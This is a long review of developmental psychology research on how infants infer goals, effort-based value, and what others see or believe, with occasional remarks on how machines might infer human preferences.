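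Hernik and Southgate responded in *Theories, evidence and intuitions about infants' attributions of goals* that the unnecessary detours were just as long as the necessary ones and should have looked just as effortful. This is not decisive, because the same effort can suggest different goals. Someone who walks a mile to the only open shop probably wants something from it, while someone who takes a mile-long loop to the shop next door may just want a walk. Their better argument came from studies in which infants expected an efficient agent to make contact with an object although they had never seen the agent do so. In those studies, efficiency seems to have helped infants identify the goal itself.

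The disagreement is hard to settle with Woodward's test, because the test detects a goal only if the infant expects the agent to pursue it again. An infant who thought the agent wanted the object this time, but had no expectation about next time, would respond the same way as an infant who saw no goal. Hernik and Southgate suggested using brain imaging to distinguish the two cases.

### Simpler explanations

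Infants might look longer at a new choice for reasons unrelated to goals, such as finding the new object more interesting. Hernik and Southgate checked this by showing infants both objects standing still before the test, and no group looked reliably longer at either. Infants might also associate the hand with the toy it touches. Researchers usually check for this by removing the second toy during familiarisation, as *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* describes for seven-month-olds.

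In this check, the second toy is entirely new at the test, and its novelty might mask an effect. The wall experiment avoids this problem because all three groups saw the block end up beside the same object equally often and along the same paths, and the second object was equally new to all of them. A simple association between block and object should therefore have been equally strong in every group.

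In a broader explanation of related experiments on infants' understanding of beliefs, Cecilia Heyes (2014) proposed that infants may be reacting to unfamiliar combinations of colours, shapes and movements. Scott and Baillargeon replied in *How fresh a look?* with ten conditions in which the Woodward effect appears or disappears. For example, it appears when the person stares at the toy but doesn't reach for it because she is holding a cup with both hands. They call the evidence against perceptual novelty as an explanation overwhelming.

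That is too strong, since many of the ten findings are of equal looking, and changing the person also changes what infants see. But it would be hard to explain the whole set with a single novelty account. The stare is especially hard to explain by an association between hand and toy, because the hand never goes near the toy.

### What the assumptions buy an observer

Assuming that reaches are aimed at objects reduces the number of candidate goals. With four toys in four places, an observer who considers toys, places and every combination of the two has 24 candidates, while one who considers only toys has four. The assumption also lets the observer make a prediction when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for Woodward's infants.

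The more firmly an observer assumes that people reach for objects rather than places, the longer it takes to correct that assumption when it is wrong. Suppose an observer starts with odds of nine to one that a reach is for a toy and not a spot, and expects people to act on their goal nine times in ten. If those figures are right, the observer will correctly predict 82 per cent of reaches after the toys first move, compared with 50 per cent for an observer with no opinion. Now suppose the person wants the spot and reaches there even though it holds a different toy. That reach is nine times as likely if the goal is the spot, so the odds become even. After another such reach, they are nine to one in favour of the spot. An observer who started with even odds would reach those odds one observation sooner, while one who gave places zero probability would never change their mind, however many reaches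 they saw.

Keeping a separate record for each agent prevents one person's choices from cancelling out another's. Suppose Ann chooses tea on eight mornings and Ben chooses coffee on eight. An observer can predict the next choice by adding one imaginary choice of each drink to the record and using the resulting proportions. With separate records, the observer gives Ann a 9 in 10 chance of choosing tea and Ben the same chance of choosing coffee. With one pooled record of eight teas and eight coffees, the observer gives each of them a one in two chance of choosing tea, the same prediction as before seeing any choices.

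A machine that keeps separate records has to learn about each new person from scratch, which is wasteful for things that people share, such as the meanings of words. Infants seem to treat word meanings and preferences differently. Henderson and Woodward found that nine-month-olds extended an object's name from one speaker to another but did not extend a preference. A machine could combine the two approaches by starting with what most people choose and letting each person's record gradually override it.

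The order of a person's choices, and not just their number, affects whether infants attribute a goal. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that in Duh and Wang's study, 14-month-olds could attribute a goal to someone who behaved inconsistently, but only if the person's first three actions were on the same object. When the inconsistency came early, the same number of actions on that object was not enough. Giving extra weight to early behaviour may help an infant settle on a goal quickly, but it would be a poor way to learn about someone who tries several things before finding a favourite.

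### Goals that are not objects

People often want to be in a place. If someone takes the same window seat on every train for the view, an observer who looks for an object might wrongly conclude that they want the seat itself. Older infants seem to handle some of these cases. Woo and colleagues cite evidence that they interpret climbing as aimed at a place, such as the top of a hill, but reaching as aimed at an object. An observer could copy this by adjusting the starting odds that a goal is a place or an object to the kind of action.

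Goals can also be states of the world. A woman who opens a window may be doing so only as a means to a cooler room. An observer who infers that she likes open windows will wrongly expect her to open them in cold weather, and won't expect her to switch on a fan instead when it is hot.

Activities are harder still, because their end point may not matter. A jogger runs round a park and finishes where he started. A child climbs the ladder of a slide, slides down and climbs up again. If a robot inferred that her goal was to reach the bottom of the slide, it might lift her off the ladder and put her on the ground.

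Keeping separate records for each agent leads to errors when a person acts on someone else's preference. An assistant who buys a flat white every morning may be buying it for her manager, in which case a colleague will buy the same drink when she is ill. Infants tend not to carry a goal from one person to another, so they would not expect the colleague to buy it unless they knew about the errand. The reverse problem arises when several people use one account. A streaming service that treats a family as a single viewer will attribute a love of both cartoons and war documentaries to one person, and may recommend films that combine the two.

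## Efficient action, and effort as a sign of value

An agent's route, as well as where it ends up, is evidence about its goal, because a route that makes sense for one goal often wastes effort for another. Infants seem to notice this. In Csibra and colleagues' study, one-year-olds who had watched a ball fly over a barrier expected it to go straight to the target once the barrier was gone. An observer who assumes that agents take the available route requiring the least effort can also guess a goal before the agent reaches it, infer an obstacle that is out of sight, and perhaps judge how much the agent wants something.

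### The teleological stance

In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) describe the teleological stance as a way of relating an action, its end state and the constraints of the situation through the principle of rational action. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) argue that a goal explains an action only if the action seems the most justifiable way to reach it under the circumstances. In their experiments, that means the shortest path that doesn't go through anything solid.

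If an observer knows two of these elements, the principle helps them work out the third. Suppose a man stands in a town square, 40 metres from a bench. A long wall crosses the square halfway between him and the bench, and its nearer end is 15 metres to the left of the straight line to the bench. He walks 25 metres to that end of the wall and another 25 metres to the bench, 50 metres in all.

An observer who knows about the wall and the bench can predict that the man will walk 50 metres if the wall is standing, and 40 metres in a straight line if someone knocks it down.

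An observer who sees the wall and only the first 25 metres of the walk can infer the end state. Suppose there is also a kiosk 25 metres past the end of the wall, in line with it. The man could walk straight there in about 45 metres, so going to the wall's end first would add about five metres. The first 25 metres are part of the shortest route to the bench, so the bench is the better guess.

An observer who sees the whole walk to the bench, but can't see the wall because a lorry is parked in front of it, can infer the constraint. Something must be blocking the direct route, because otherwise the man would have taken it and walked ten metres less.

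Knowing two of the elements doesn't always determine the third. The first half of the man's walk fits any destination behind the wall that he would reach soonest by going round that end. A pond would explain the bend in his path as well as a wall does. Sometimes no goal fits the movement. Schachner and Carey (2013) point out that inefficient movement is evidence against a candidate goal, and that people all over the world watch dance and ritual, where the movements are rarely an efficient way to reach a place.

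None of this requires any idea of a mind. Csibra and Gergely compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a future state of the world, while "it wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken. Both predict the same crossing. The simpler answer fails when an agent is wrong about the world, as the man would be if he hadn't heard that the wall was gone. Csibra and Gergely propose that children start with goals and constraints and later turn them into desires and beliefs. In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) supports the idea that attributing goals and reasoning about mental states are separate abilities. He cites findings that autistic people, who often have difficulty with tests of reasoning about mental states, attribute goals to animated shapes much as other people do. These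 findings fit the proposal but provide little evidence about which ability babies develop first.

### Three inferences in the laboratory

The original experiment tested whether infants predict a new action. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. After the infants habituated, the rectangle disappeared, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. In a control condition, infants saw the same jumps and test events, but during habituation the rectangle stood behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. They did not look longer at the jump, so jumping was not simply more interesting to watch.

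Csibra and colleagues' 1999 experiments with the flying ball extended the finding to nine-month-olds. This line of work also included six-month-olds, but Csibra's review reports the effect only at nine and twelve months.

Csibra, Bíró and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, then tested the other two inferences.

| What the infant knows | What is missing | Scene | What 12-month-olds looked at longer |
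|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints and end state | Action | A circle jumps over a rectangle, which then disappears | The circle still jumps |
| Action and constraints | End state | A large ball chases a small one off screen | The small ball stops and the large one goes past it |
| Action and end state | Constraints | A ball jumps over a hidden part of the scene | There is nothing there to jump over |

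In the chase, the small ball slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers, and the large ball went around them and continued in the same direction. During habituation, infants never saw the large ball catch the small one. One group then saw the gap widen, and looked longer when the large ball still took the detour than when it went through. Another group saw what happened beyond the edge of the original scene, as shown in the table. The difference in looking time was statistically significant in both groups.

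Infants might have looked longer at the large ball going past because that ending involved more movement or was more interesting. In *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, Wagner and Carey (2005) repeated the test with 20 infants, equalised the total movement in the two endings, and added a control group whose event did not begin with a chase. They replicated the original finding.

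In the hidden-obstacle result, empty space behind the screen breaks no law of physics, so infants' surprise at it suggests that they thought the ball had a reason to jump. But an infant who had merely learned that things usually fly over obstacles could react the same way without any thought of a goal. Csibra, Bíró and colleagues also found that the ability to infer unseen parts of an action changes between nine and twelve months, so predicting a new action may come before the other two inferences.

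The ability to infer a goal from a failed attempt seems to develop later still. When Andrew Meltzoff had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do something with an unfamiliar object, the infants copied what the adult had been trying to do, not the failure. In a later study, 12-month-olds did not do this. Csibra suggests that this task is harder than the chase because infants have to replace the outcome they saw with one they didn't see.

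Infants apply similar reasoning to people. Woodward and Sommerville habituated 12-month-olds to a hand that touched one of two transparent boxes, opened it and took out a toy. They then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box, which now held the other toy. When the toys were in front of the boxes throughout, so that opening a box achieved nothing, infants did not expect the hand to follow the toy to the other box.

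### Least cost, or only a straight line

Gergely and colleagues' test compared a straight path with a bent one, so an infant could pass it using a much simpler rule, that agents go straight when nothing is in the way. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) therefore compared two bent paths. A red ball with eyes and a smile set off towards a blue cone, a barrier dropped in front of it, and the ball backed away and jumped over. The barriers were 3, 5 or 6 units high during habituation. The test barrier was only 1 unit high, and the ball cleared it with either a new, low jump of 4.5 units or a familiar jump of 9.5 units.

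The 20 six-month-olds looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds and at the low jump for 11.4 seconds. A rule about straight lines can't explain the difference, since neither jump was straight, and a preference for novelty can't either, since the high jump was the familiar one. But the infants could have learned during habituation that jumps go a fixed height above the barrier, because every habituation jump went exactly 3.5 units higher than the barrier, and so did the low test jump.

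Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021) replicated the basic result in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, running the experiment over video calls with 27 infants who watched at home on a laptop or tablet. The infants looked at the high jump for 19.7 seconds and at the low jump for 14.1. They were 6.9 to 13.1 months old, all older than those in the original sample, so the replication is not evidence that the effect appears by six months.

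Efficiency also differs from physical possibility. When a barrier disappears, the old jump is still possible, so infants who only checked whether a movement could happen would accept it as readily as the straight path. Infants need some idea of what is impossible, because a detour is efficient only if the agent can't go through the wall. But they don't seem to need to know what a body can do. Robson and Kuhlmeier cite a study by Southgate, Johnson and Csibra in which six- to eight-month-olds attributed a goal to a human arm that moved in ways no real arm could, as long as the movement was efficient.

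### An agent that has already wasted effort

People often waste effort, so an observer has to decide what to expect of someone who has just done so. In Gergely and colleagues' control condition, infants who had watched the circle jump with no obstacle in its way did not expect it to go straight afterwards. They may have stopped making predictions about that circle after seeing it jump for no reason.

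Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, found the same with a human hand and much younger babies. Their three-month-olds first spent a few minutes picking up toys with Velcro mittens. Without this experience, infants of that age in the study showed no sensitivity to efficiency. Twenty-six of the trained infants then watched a person reach in an arc over a barrier to get a ball. After the barrier was removed, they looked longer at another arched reach than at a straight one. Another 26 saw the same arched reaches with the barrier beyond the ball, out of the way, and looked about equally at the two test reaches. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.045). Skerry and colleagues concluded that infants had recognised the ball as the person's goal only if the original reaches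 were an efficient way to get it.

Liu and Spelke's other two experiments suggest the opposite. In both, six-month-olds watched the red ball make its usual high jumps while the barriers fell beyond the cone, so nothing was in its way. Some infants were then tested with the path still clear, and the others with a low barrier that fell in the ball's path for the first time.

| Jumps during habituation | Path at test | Looking at high jump | Looking at low jump |
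|---|---|---|---|
| Over a barrier in the way | New low barrier in the way | 16.2 s | 11.4 s |
| Same jumps, clear path | Clear path | 11.2 s | 12.8 s |
| Same jumps, clear path | New low barrier in the way | 12.5 s | 10.2 s |

The infants in the bottom row had seen only wasteful jumps, yet they looked reliably longer at the wasteful jump over the new barrier. The ball had not jumped over a barrier during habituation, so they could not have learned that it always clears one by 3.5 units. This is the best evidence that infants already expect efficient action when they come to the experiment.

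The studies may be compatible, because the scenes changed in different ways. In the older control conditions, the agent had a clear path both at first and at the test, so an infant who had seen it waste effort had good reason to think it might do so again. Liu and Spelke's new barrier created a situation in which the infant had never seen the ball act. They propose that infants hold an overhypothesis, a general assumption about what agents are like that guides expectations in each new situation. On this view, an infant who sees an agent waste effort stops expecting efficient action in that situation but still expects it in new ones. Adults do something similar. If a friend wanders in circles round an empty car park while talking on the phone, we still don't expect her to walk to the far end of a fence that has a gate in the middle.

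This reconciliation assumes that the results in the second and third rows of the table differ, which is less certain than it looks. One result was significant and the other was not, but the difference between them, calculated from Liu and Spelke's published estimates, is about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. With 20 infants in each group, chance could account for the difference.

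Infants might also have worked out the goal during the test. The test animations played on a loop, and a low jump over a real barrier is an efficient way to reach the cone, so seeing it could have given infants their first good reason to think the cone was the ball's goal. Hernik and Southgate argued that a straight approach along a clear path is weaker evidence of a goal, which would explain why the older control groups showed no preference. On this account, infants make sense of one jump but not the other, without carrying over a general expectation from earlier scenes. An experimenter could test this by stopping the animation as the new barrier lands and recording where infants look before the ball jumps.

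The practical difference is large for a machine. Suppose a household robot watches a man pace around the kitchen during a phone call. If the robot stopped inferring goals from all his actions because of the pacing, it would learn nothing when he went to the fridge. Assuming that all his movements were efficient could also do harm, because the robot would have to invent a reason for the pacing.

### From effort to value

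The amount of necessary effort an agent accepts can also show how much it wants something. Luo and Choi assumed this in their account of the block that went round a wall.

The naive utility calculus sets out this everyday reasoning as a formula. It is "naive" in the sense that it describes how ordinary people think about each other, and not how an economist would. An agent chooses the action with the highest utility, where

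U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

R(S) is the reward of the end state S, and C(A) is the cost of the action A that leads to it. The cost depends on the agent and the situation.

Suppose jumping a low barrier takes 1 unit of effort, a medium one 3 and a tall one 5, and staying put is worth 0. An agent values a square at 2 and a triangle at 4, in the same units. It will jump the low barrier for the square, because 2 − 1 = 1, but refuse the medium one, because 2 − 3 = −1. For the triangle, it will jump the medium barrier (4 − 3 = 1) but refuse the tall one (4 − 5 = −1).

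An observer who sees only the jumps and refusals can infer that the square must be worth more than 1 and less than 3, and the triangle more than 3 and less than 5. The observer can't recover the exact values, but the triangle is clearly worth more. If both are then equally easy to reach, the agent should choose the triangle. If the agent sometimes makes the worse choice, as in models of Boltzmann-rational agents, these limits become probabilistic.

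The refusals are essential because the two successful jumps alone would show only that the square is worth at least 1 and the triangle at least 3, so the square could still be worth 10. Similarly, a woman who walks two minutes to buy bread and 20 minutes to buy cake may want the bread just as much and simply be closer to the baker.

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants make this inference. An animated character made a small effort but refused to make a medium one to reach one target, and made a medium effort but refused to make a large one to reach the other. It then stood on level ground between the two targets and approached one. Eighty ten-month-olds took part in three experiments, which presented the effort in different ways.

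| Source of the cost | Infants | Looking when the agent chose the lower-value target | Looking when it chose the higher-value target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

In every experiment, infants looked longer when the agent chose the target it had worked less hard to reach. The agent had approached and refused each target equally often, so infants could not have learned its preference by counting its choices. Liu and colleagues also checked the physical features that usually go with effort. Higher jumps were longer and faster, so the researchers used the ramps to control for distance and speed. The agent still climbed higher on steeper ramps, so in the last experiment it jumped across gaps, and all the jumps reached the same height. The jumps over barriers and gaps also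 took the same time whatever their size. None of these features alone explains all three results.

They compared a computer model of the full calculus with simpler models that used only costs, only rewards, or particular visible cues. Only the full model matched both these results and those of several earlier infant studies. This shows that subtracting costs from rewards is enough to produce the pattern, but it doesn't show that infants do the subtraction.

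Infants could have solved the task with simpler reasoning. The agent crossed the medium obstacle for one target and refused to cross it for the other, so an infant could tell which target the agent preferred by comparing just those two events, without knowing that a taller barrier takes more effort to cross than a shorter one. And in all three experiments the agent got past a bigger obstacle for its preferred target, so a rule of thumb about obstacle size would work as well as an abstract idea of effort. Liu and colleagues' broader interpretation is plausible because it also covers the earlier studies, but the results of these experiments can be explained without it.

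Some evidence suggests that infants use effort to predict which goal an agent will choose, as well as how it will get there. In *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, infants aged 14 to 16 months saw an agent that could reach either of two identical outcomes, one with less effort than the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked more towards the easier one. The study is useful because it measures what infants predict, while most of the other evidence here measures how they react afterwards.

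### What infants count as a cost

In Liu and Spelke's experiments, the less efficient jump was also the longer one, and they acknowledge that the infants may have considered only the length or directness of the path. The ramps are better evidence for something like effort, because the distance stayed the same while the slope changed. But that evidence comes from ten-month-olds, so it can't show that younger infants understand effort in the same way.

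It is unclear what even ten-month-olds have in mind. They may be thinking of the effort an agent feels, or of physical work, the force needed to move a body over a distance. Liu and colleagues also point out that planning takes mental effort and that some actions are risky, but their experiments don't show whether infants weigh mental effort or risk against rewards. The trials with gaps come closest to testing risk, since infants first watched a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter, but the wider gaps also required longer jumps.

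When agents work together, an observer also has to decide whose effort to count. *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* describes an animation in which one agent pushes a ball through a gap in a wall and another takes it the rest of the way. As the title suggests, infants expected the pair to keep their total effort low. An observer who judged each agent separately could mistake a detour that helps the other agent for a pointless one.

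The same action can also take more effort for one agent than for another. If a fit adult and a toddler both climb three flights of stairs to see a neighbour's cat, the toddler has probably shown more enthusiasm for the cat. An observer who measured effort by the number of stairs would conclude that they like it equally.

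## What an agent can see and know

An agent can choose only among the options it knows about. If an observer counts an option the agent never noticed, the agent appears to have rejected it, and the observer infers a dislike that doesn't exist.

### Walking past the better café

Suppose a woman who is new to a town walks past a small café and has lunch at a larger one at the end of the street. The small café has scaffolding across its front, so she may not have noticed it. Before seeing where she eats, an observer who knows the town thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would prefer the small café, as most people there do. The observer also expects anyone who knows about both cafés to choose their favourite nine times in ten.

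If she knew about both cafés, her choice is nine times as likely if she prefers the larger one, so the chance that she prefers the small one falls to 21 per cent. But if she missed the small café, she would have gone to the larger one whatever her tastes. An observer who thinks she had an even chance of missing it should therefore change their mind much less.

| What the observer assumes | Chance that she prefers the small café, after one lunch at the larger one | After five lunches there |
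|---|---|---|
| She knows about both cafés | 21% | Less than 0.01% |
| She is equally likely to know about the small café or not | 57% | 59% |
| She does not know about the small café | 70% | 70% |

The last column assumes that she learns nothing new about the cafés during the week. Five lunches make an observer who takes her knowledge for granted almost certain of her taste, even if the scaffolding is the whole explanation. An observer who is unsure what she knows becomes more confident that she never noticed the small café. That probability rises from 50 per cent to 75 after one lunch and 85 after five. The calculation adds up the ways in which she could have come to make her choice:

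P(preference | choice) ∝ P(preference) × sum over what she might know of P(knowledge) × P(choice | preference, knowledge)

More lunches behind the scaffolding will never reveal which café she prefers, but one lunch after the builders take it down might.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) generalised this inference in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. An agent in their model assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, such as an 85 per cent chance that a restaurant is open. It updates these probabilities when it sees something new, and tends to choose the action with the highest expected value given its beliefs. The observer searches for combinations of beliefs and preferences that would explain the agent's path.

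In one example, a man walks through a small grid of streets towards a noodle shop, which is closed, and ends up at a vegetarian café. If he was fairly sure the shop was open, the best explanation of his path is that he likes noodles a lot. If he knew it was closed, his path is equally likely whether he loves noodles or hates them.

Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain that path, and another 31 to explain why someone went to a doughnut shop when an identical-looking one was closer. Some wrote that the man had expected the noodle shop to be open, or had not known about the closer doughnut shop. The model's three most plausible kinds of explanation for each path matched the participants', and both ranked mistaken beliefs and simple preferences above giving in to temptation. This shows that the model captures how people ordinarily reason. Whether that reasoning is correct can't be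 tested here, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check.

### Wanting a truck that isn't there

Sometimes what an agent most wants never appears in the scene. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed adults animations of a character looking for lunch. There are three kinds of food truck (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two places to park, and a building blocks his view of the far one. In one animation he sees a Korean truck in the near place, walks past it until he can see a Lebanese truck in the far one, and then goes back to the Korean truck, which suggests that he was hoping to find the Mexican truck.

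The man walked past the Korean truck, so he must like some other food better. He turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so he likes Korean food better than Lebanese. Of the six possible rankings of the three foods, only Mexican first, Korean second and Lebanese third fits both actions. The walk also shows that he thought the Mexican truck might be round the corner, since he would not have looked if he had been sure it wasn't there.

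An observer who assumes the man knew where the trucks were would expect him to go straight to the Korean truck. The observer therefore has to dismiss the extra walk as a mistake, and will probably conclude that Korean food is the man's favourite.

Participants rated how much the character liked each food and what he had expected to find in the far parking place. Baker and colleagues' model inferred the same things by working out which combinations of beliefs and desires would have led a sensible planner to walk that way. Its inferences closely matched the average adult ratings, though more closely for desires than for beliefs. A version in which the character knew the whole scene did worse.

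### Not seeing, not knowing and being wrong

Adults in these experiments had to consider several ways a person's view of the world can be limited. Suppose a man wants a biscuit, and his flatmate keeps the biscuits in either a blue tin or a red one.

| What the man lacks | How it might happen | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual access: he can't see the biscuits at the moment | The flatmate stands a cereal box in front of an open tin | He doesn't react to the biscuits, but reaches for them when the box is gone |
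| Knowledge: he has no idea which tin they are in | He was out when the flatmate put them away | He asks, or tries the tins in no particular order |
| A true belief: he is wrong about where they are | He saw them go into the blue tin, and the flatmate later moved them to the red one | He goes straight to the blue tin and is surprised to find it empty |

A person can know where something is without being able to perceive it, as when the man remembers which tin he closed. Ignorance and false belief are harder to tell apart by watching, because an ignorant man will also open the blue tin first half the time. A third tin would help, because the ignorant man would then start with the blue one only a third of the time, while the man with the false belief would still go to it first.

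Allowing for a false belief also seems to require more of an observer than allowing for ignorance. The observer can allow for someone's ignorance by leaving a fact out of their own picture of the scene, but for a false belief they have to replace the fact with something they know to be untrue. For this reason, Baillargeon and colleagues group ignorance with knowledge and false belief with pretence.

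### When someone can't see the other toy

Luo and Johnson (2009), in *Recognizing the role of perception in action at 6 months*, adapted Woodward's test to ask whether infants consider what an agent can see. Six-month-olds watched a woman repeatedly reach for one of two toys. When she could see both, the infants took her reaches as a sign that she preferred that toy. They did not when a screen hid the second toy from her or when she sat with her back to it, although the infants could see both toys.

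This is the right response to the café problem. But a screen or a turned back also makes a toy harder to reach, so the infants may have considered what the woman could reach rather than what she could see.

An earlier study by Luo and Baillargeon (2007), which *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication* describes alongside this one, helps to rule that out for older infants. When the second toy stood behind a transparent screen, 12.5-month-olds attributed a preference to the woman, although the screen would have been as much in her way as an opaque one. They also did so when she had put the toy behind an opaque screen herself, so she knew it was there but couldn't see it.

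The evidence from younger infants is less settled. In *Visual perspective-taking ability in 7- and 12-month-old infants*, Ikeda, Kanakogi and Hirai (2022) wrote that it was still unknown whether infants under 12 months can work out what another person sees.

Infants also have some ability to remember what another person has missed. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes a study by Tomasello and Haberl in which infants played with three toys, one of which an adult had not seen. When the adult excitedly asked for one of the toys, 12-month-olds tended to give her the one that was new to her.

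MacPherson and Moore made the task harder by including a toy that was new to the infant but not to the adult. Thirteen-month-olds then chose the toy new to themselves, and only 19-month-olds chose the one new to the adult. Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007) concluded that 14-month-olds need to share an experience with a person to learn what she has seen, and that watching her look at something is not enough.

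### The evidence on false belief

Before 2005, most psychologists thought that children could not understand false beliefs until about age four, when they begin to pass tests in which an experimenter asks them where someone will look. *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) replaced the question with a looking-time test. Fifteen-month-olds saw a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy moved to the other box without her seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had left it.

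The infants may have expected her to act on a false belief, but simpler rules predict the same result. One is that people look for things where they last saw them. Another is that people who miss something get it wrong, and only one of the two boxes is wrong. Moll and colleagues take the finding as evidence that infants know what others have witnessed, whether or not it also shows that they understand belief.

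Some related findings are also open to weaker interpretations. In *Longer looking to agent with false belief at 7 but not 6 months of age*, seven-month-olds looked longer at an agent with a false belief than at one with a true belief. They could have noticed that the agent had missed something without working out what it believed. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* reports that infants extend a belief from one person to another, which they don't do with preferences. If so, they may not be keeping track of what each person believes.

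Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) tested whether 25-month-olds would look ahead to the place where someone with a false belief was about to search. Most did, but the study included only 20 children, ten in each of two conditions. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis and colleagues (2021) failed to reproduce the result with a larger sample, even though some of the original researchers took part.

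Other replication attempts have gone badly too. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) describes Kulke and Rakoczy's review of 65 published and unpublished studies, which used several methods. Failures and partial successes outnumbered full replications. In many of the looking-ahead studies, children did not anticipate the agent's action even in the simple opening trials, so their behaviour in the test revealed little about whether they understood the agent's beliefs.

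A newer experiment had more success with a different measure. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, Woo (2022) showed 15-month-olds a bear puppet that kept reaching for the same toy while two rabbits watched. The toy then moved to another box. When the bear came back, one rabbit opened the old box for it and the other opened the new one.

Chuey and colleagues found that when the rabbits had seen the toy being moved, 17 of 22 infants reached for the rabbit that opened the new box. When the rabbits had missed the move, 19 of 24 reached for the one that opened the old box, although the toy was no longer there. Another 48 infants, tested by video call, showed the same preferences more weakly, looking at the favoured rabbit for 58 and 57 per cent of the time in the two conditions.

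The infants seem to have preferred the rabbit that was trying to help. If they had thought the absent rabbits were merely ignorant, they would have had little reason to prefer the one at the old box. A record of where each rabbit last saw the toy would still be enough to explain this preference, though. Other laboratories also need to replicate the finding.

### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies 2, an international collaboration, set out to test these claims on a much larger scale. Its members include researchers who reported the original findings and researchers who failed to replicate them. They started with the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance, and have not yet tested false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

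Participants watched a bear chase a mouse through a tunnel with two exits, each leading to a box. In four opening trials, the mouse hid in one box and the bear followed it. Both age groups looked ahead to the correct exit more often than chance. In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other, either while the bear watched or while it was away. The bear then entered the tunnel, and the researchers measured which exit participants looked at during the four seconds before it came out. The percentages below are calculated from the estimates in Zimmer's dissertation, which contains the full report.

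| Participants | Looking at the mouse's exit when the bear saw the move | Looking at the mouse's exit when the bear missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved as though the bear would go to the mouse if it knew where the mouse was, and to the wrong box if it didn't. Toddlers looked at the mouse's exit in both cases, and did so more when the bear could not have known. The data were about 21 times as probable under a model in which the toddlers' looking differed between the two conditions as under one in which it didn't. Where they looked first also favored a difference, but this evidence was much weaker, with a ratio of only 2.4.

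The researchers suggest several explanations, all of them after the fact. Toddlers may have paid too little attention to the bear. While the mouse changed boxes, they glanced between the two animals about 1.3 times on average, compared with about 2.5 for adults. But toddlers who ignored the bear completely should have looked at the mouse's exit equally in both conditions. The researchers also suggest, more generously, that toddlers knew the bear was lost and expected the mouse to signal to it so that the game could continue.

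Toddlers also did strangely poorly when the bear had seen everything, which ought to be the easy case. *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory* mentions a review that found a similar pattern, with some evidence that infants form correct expectations about agents with false beliefs but little evidence that they do so for agents with true beliefs. A bigger sample won't necessarily explain this. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) look back on ten years of such projects in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* and conclude that infant research methods have limits that larger samples alone can't overcome.

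### How much counts as an early expectation

Infants' sensitivity to what an agent can currently see can be counted as an early expectation. The evidence for it is good at about one year and suggestive at six months, and it concerns the same kind of choice from which infants infer preferences. During their second year, infants also seem to become able to remember what someone has missed, but this ability depends heavily on the task. Whether infants understand false beliefs is still an open question, so false-belief understanding is a poor basis for deciding what a machine should assume.

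A machine with only the secure part could avoid the mistake about the café if it could detect that the scaffolding blocked the woman's view. But if the scaffolding came down and she walked past because she had read in an outdated guidebook that the small café closed at noon, the machine would wrongly infer that she didn't like the place, since she could see the door.

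## Whether these expectations are innate

An expectation can appear early in life without being innate. Babies who make sense of other people's reaches at three months have had three months to watch people reach. Psychologists also use "innate" in several senses, and evidence that an expectation is innate in one sense often doesn't show that it is innate in another.

### Three senses of "innate"

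In the most literal sense, an innate ability is one present at birth. Besides the self-moving shapes mentioned earlier, newborns prefer to look at faces and at the movement of living bodies, according to *When shapes are more than shapes*.

In another sense, an ability is innate if nobody has to learn it from relevant experience. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, calls a cognitive system innate if it works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things the system deals with. If such information shapes the system, it is learned. Other effects of experience, such as a concussion that changes how someone thinks, don't count as learning.

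An ability can also be innate in the sense that evolution has prepared children to develop it if they get the right input. Seeing depth with two eyes, for example, appears some months after birth, and a child with an untreated squint may never fully develop it.

A trait can be innate in one of these senses but not in another. Newborns recognise their mother's voice because they heard it in the womb, so that ability is present at birth but learned. Adult teeth grow without any learning, but they arrive years after birth. An ability that fails to develop without input may still owe most of its structure to evolution, as depth perception probably does.

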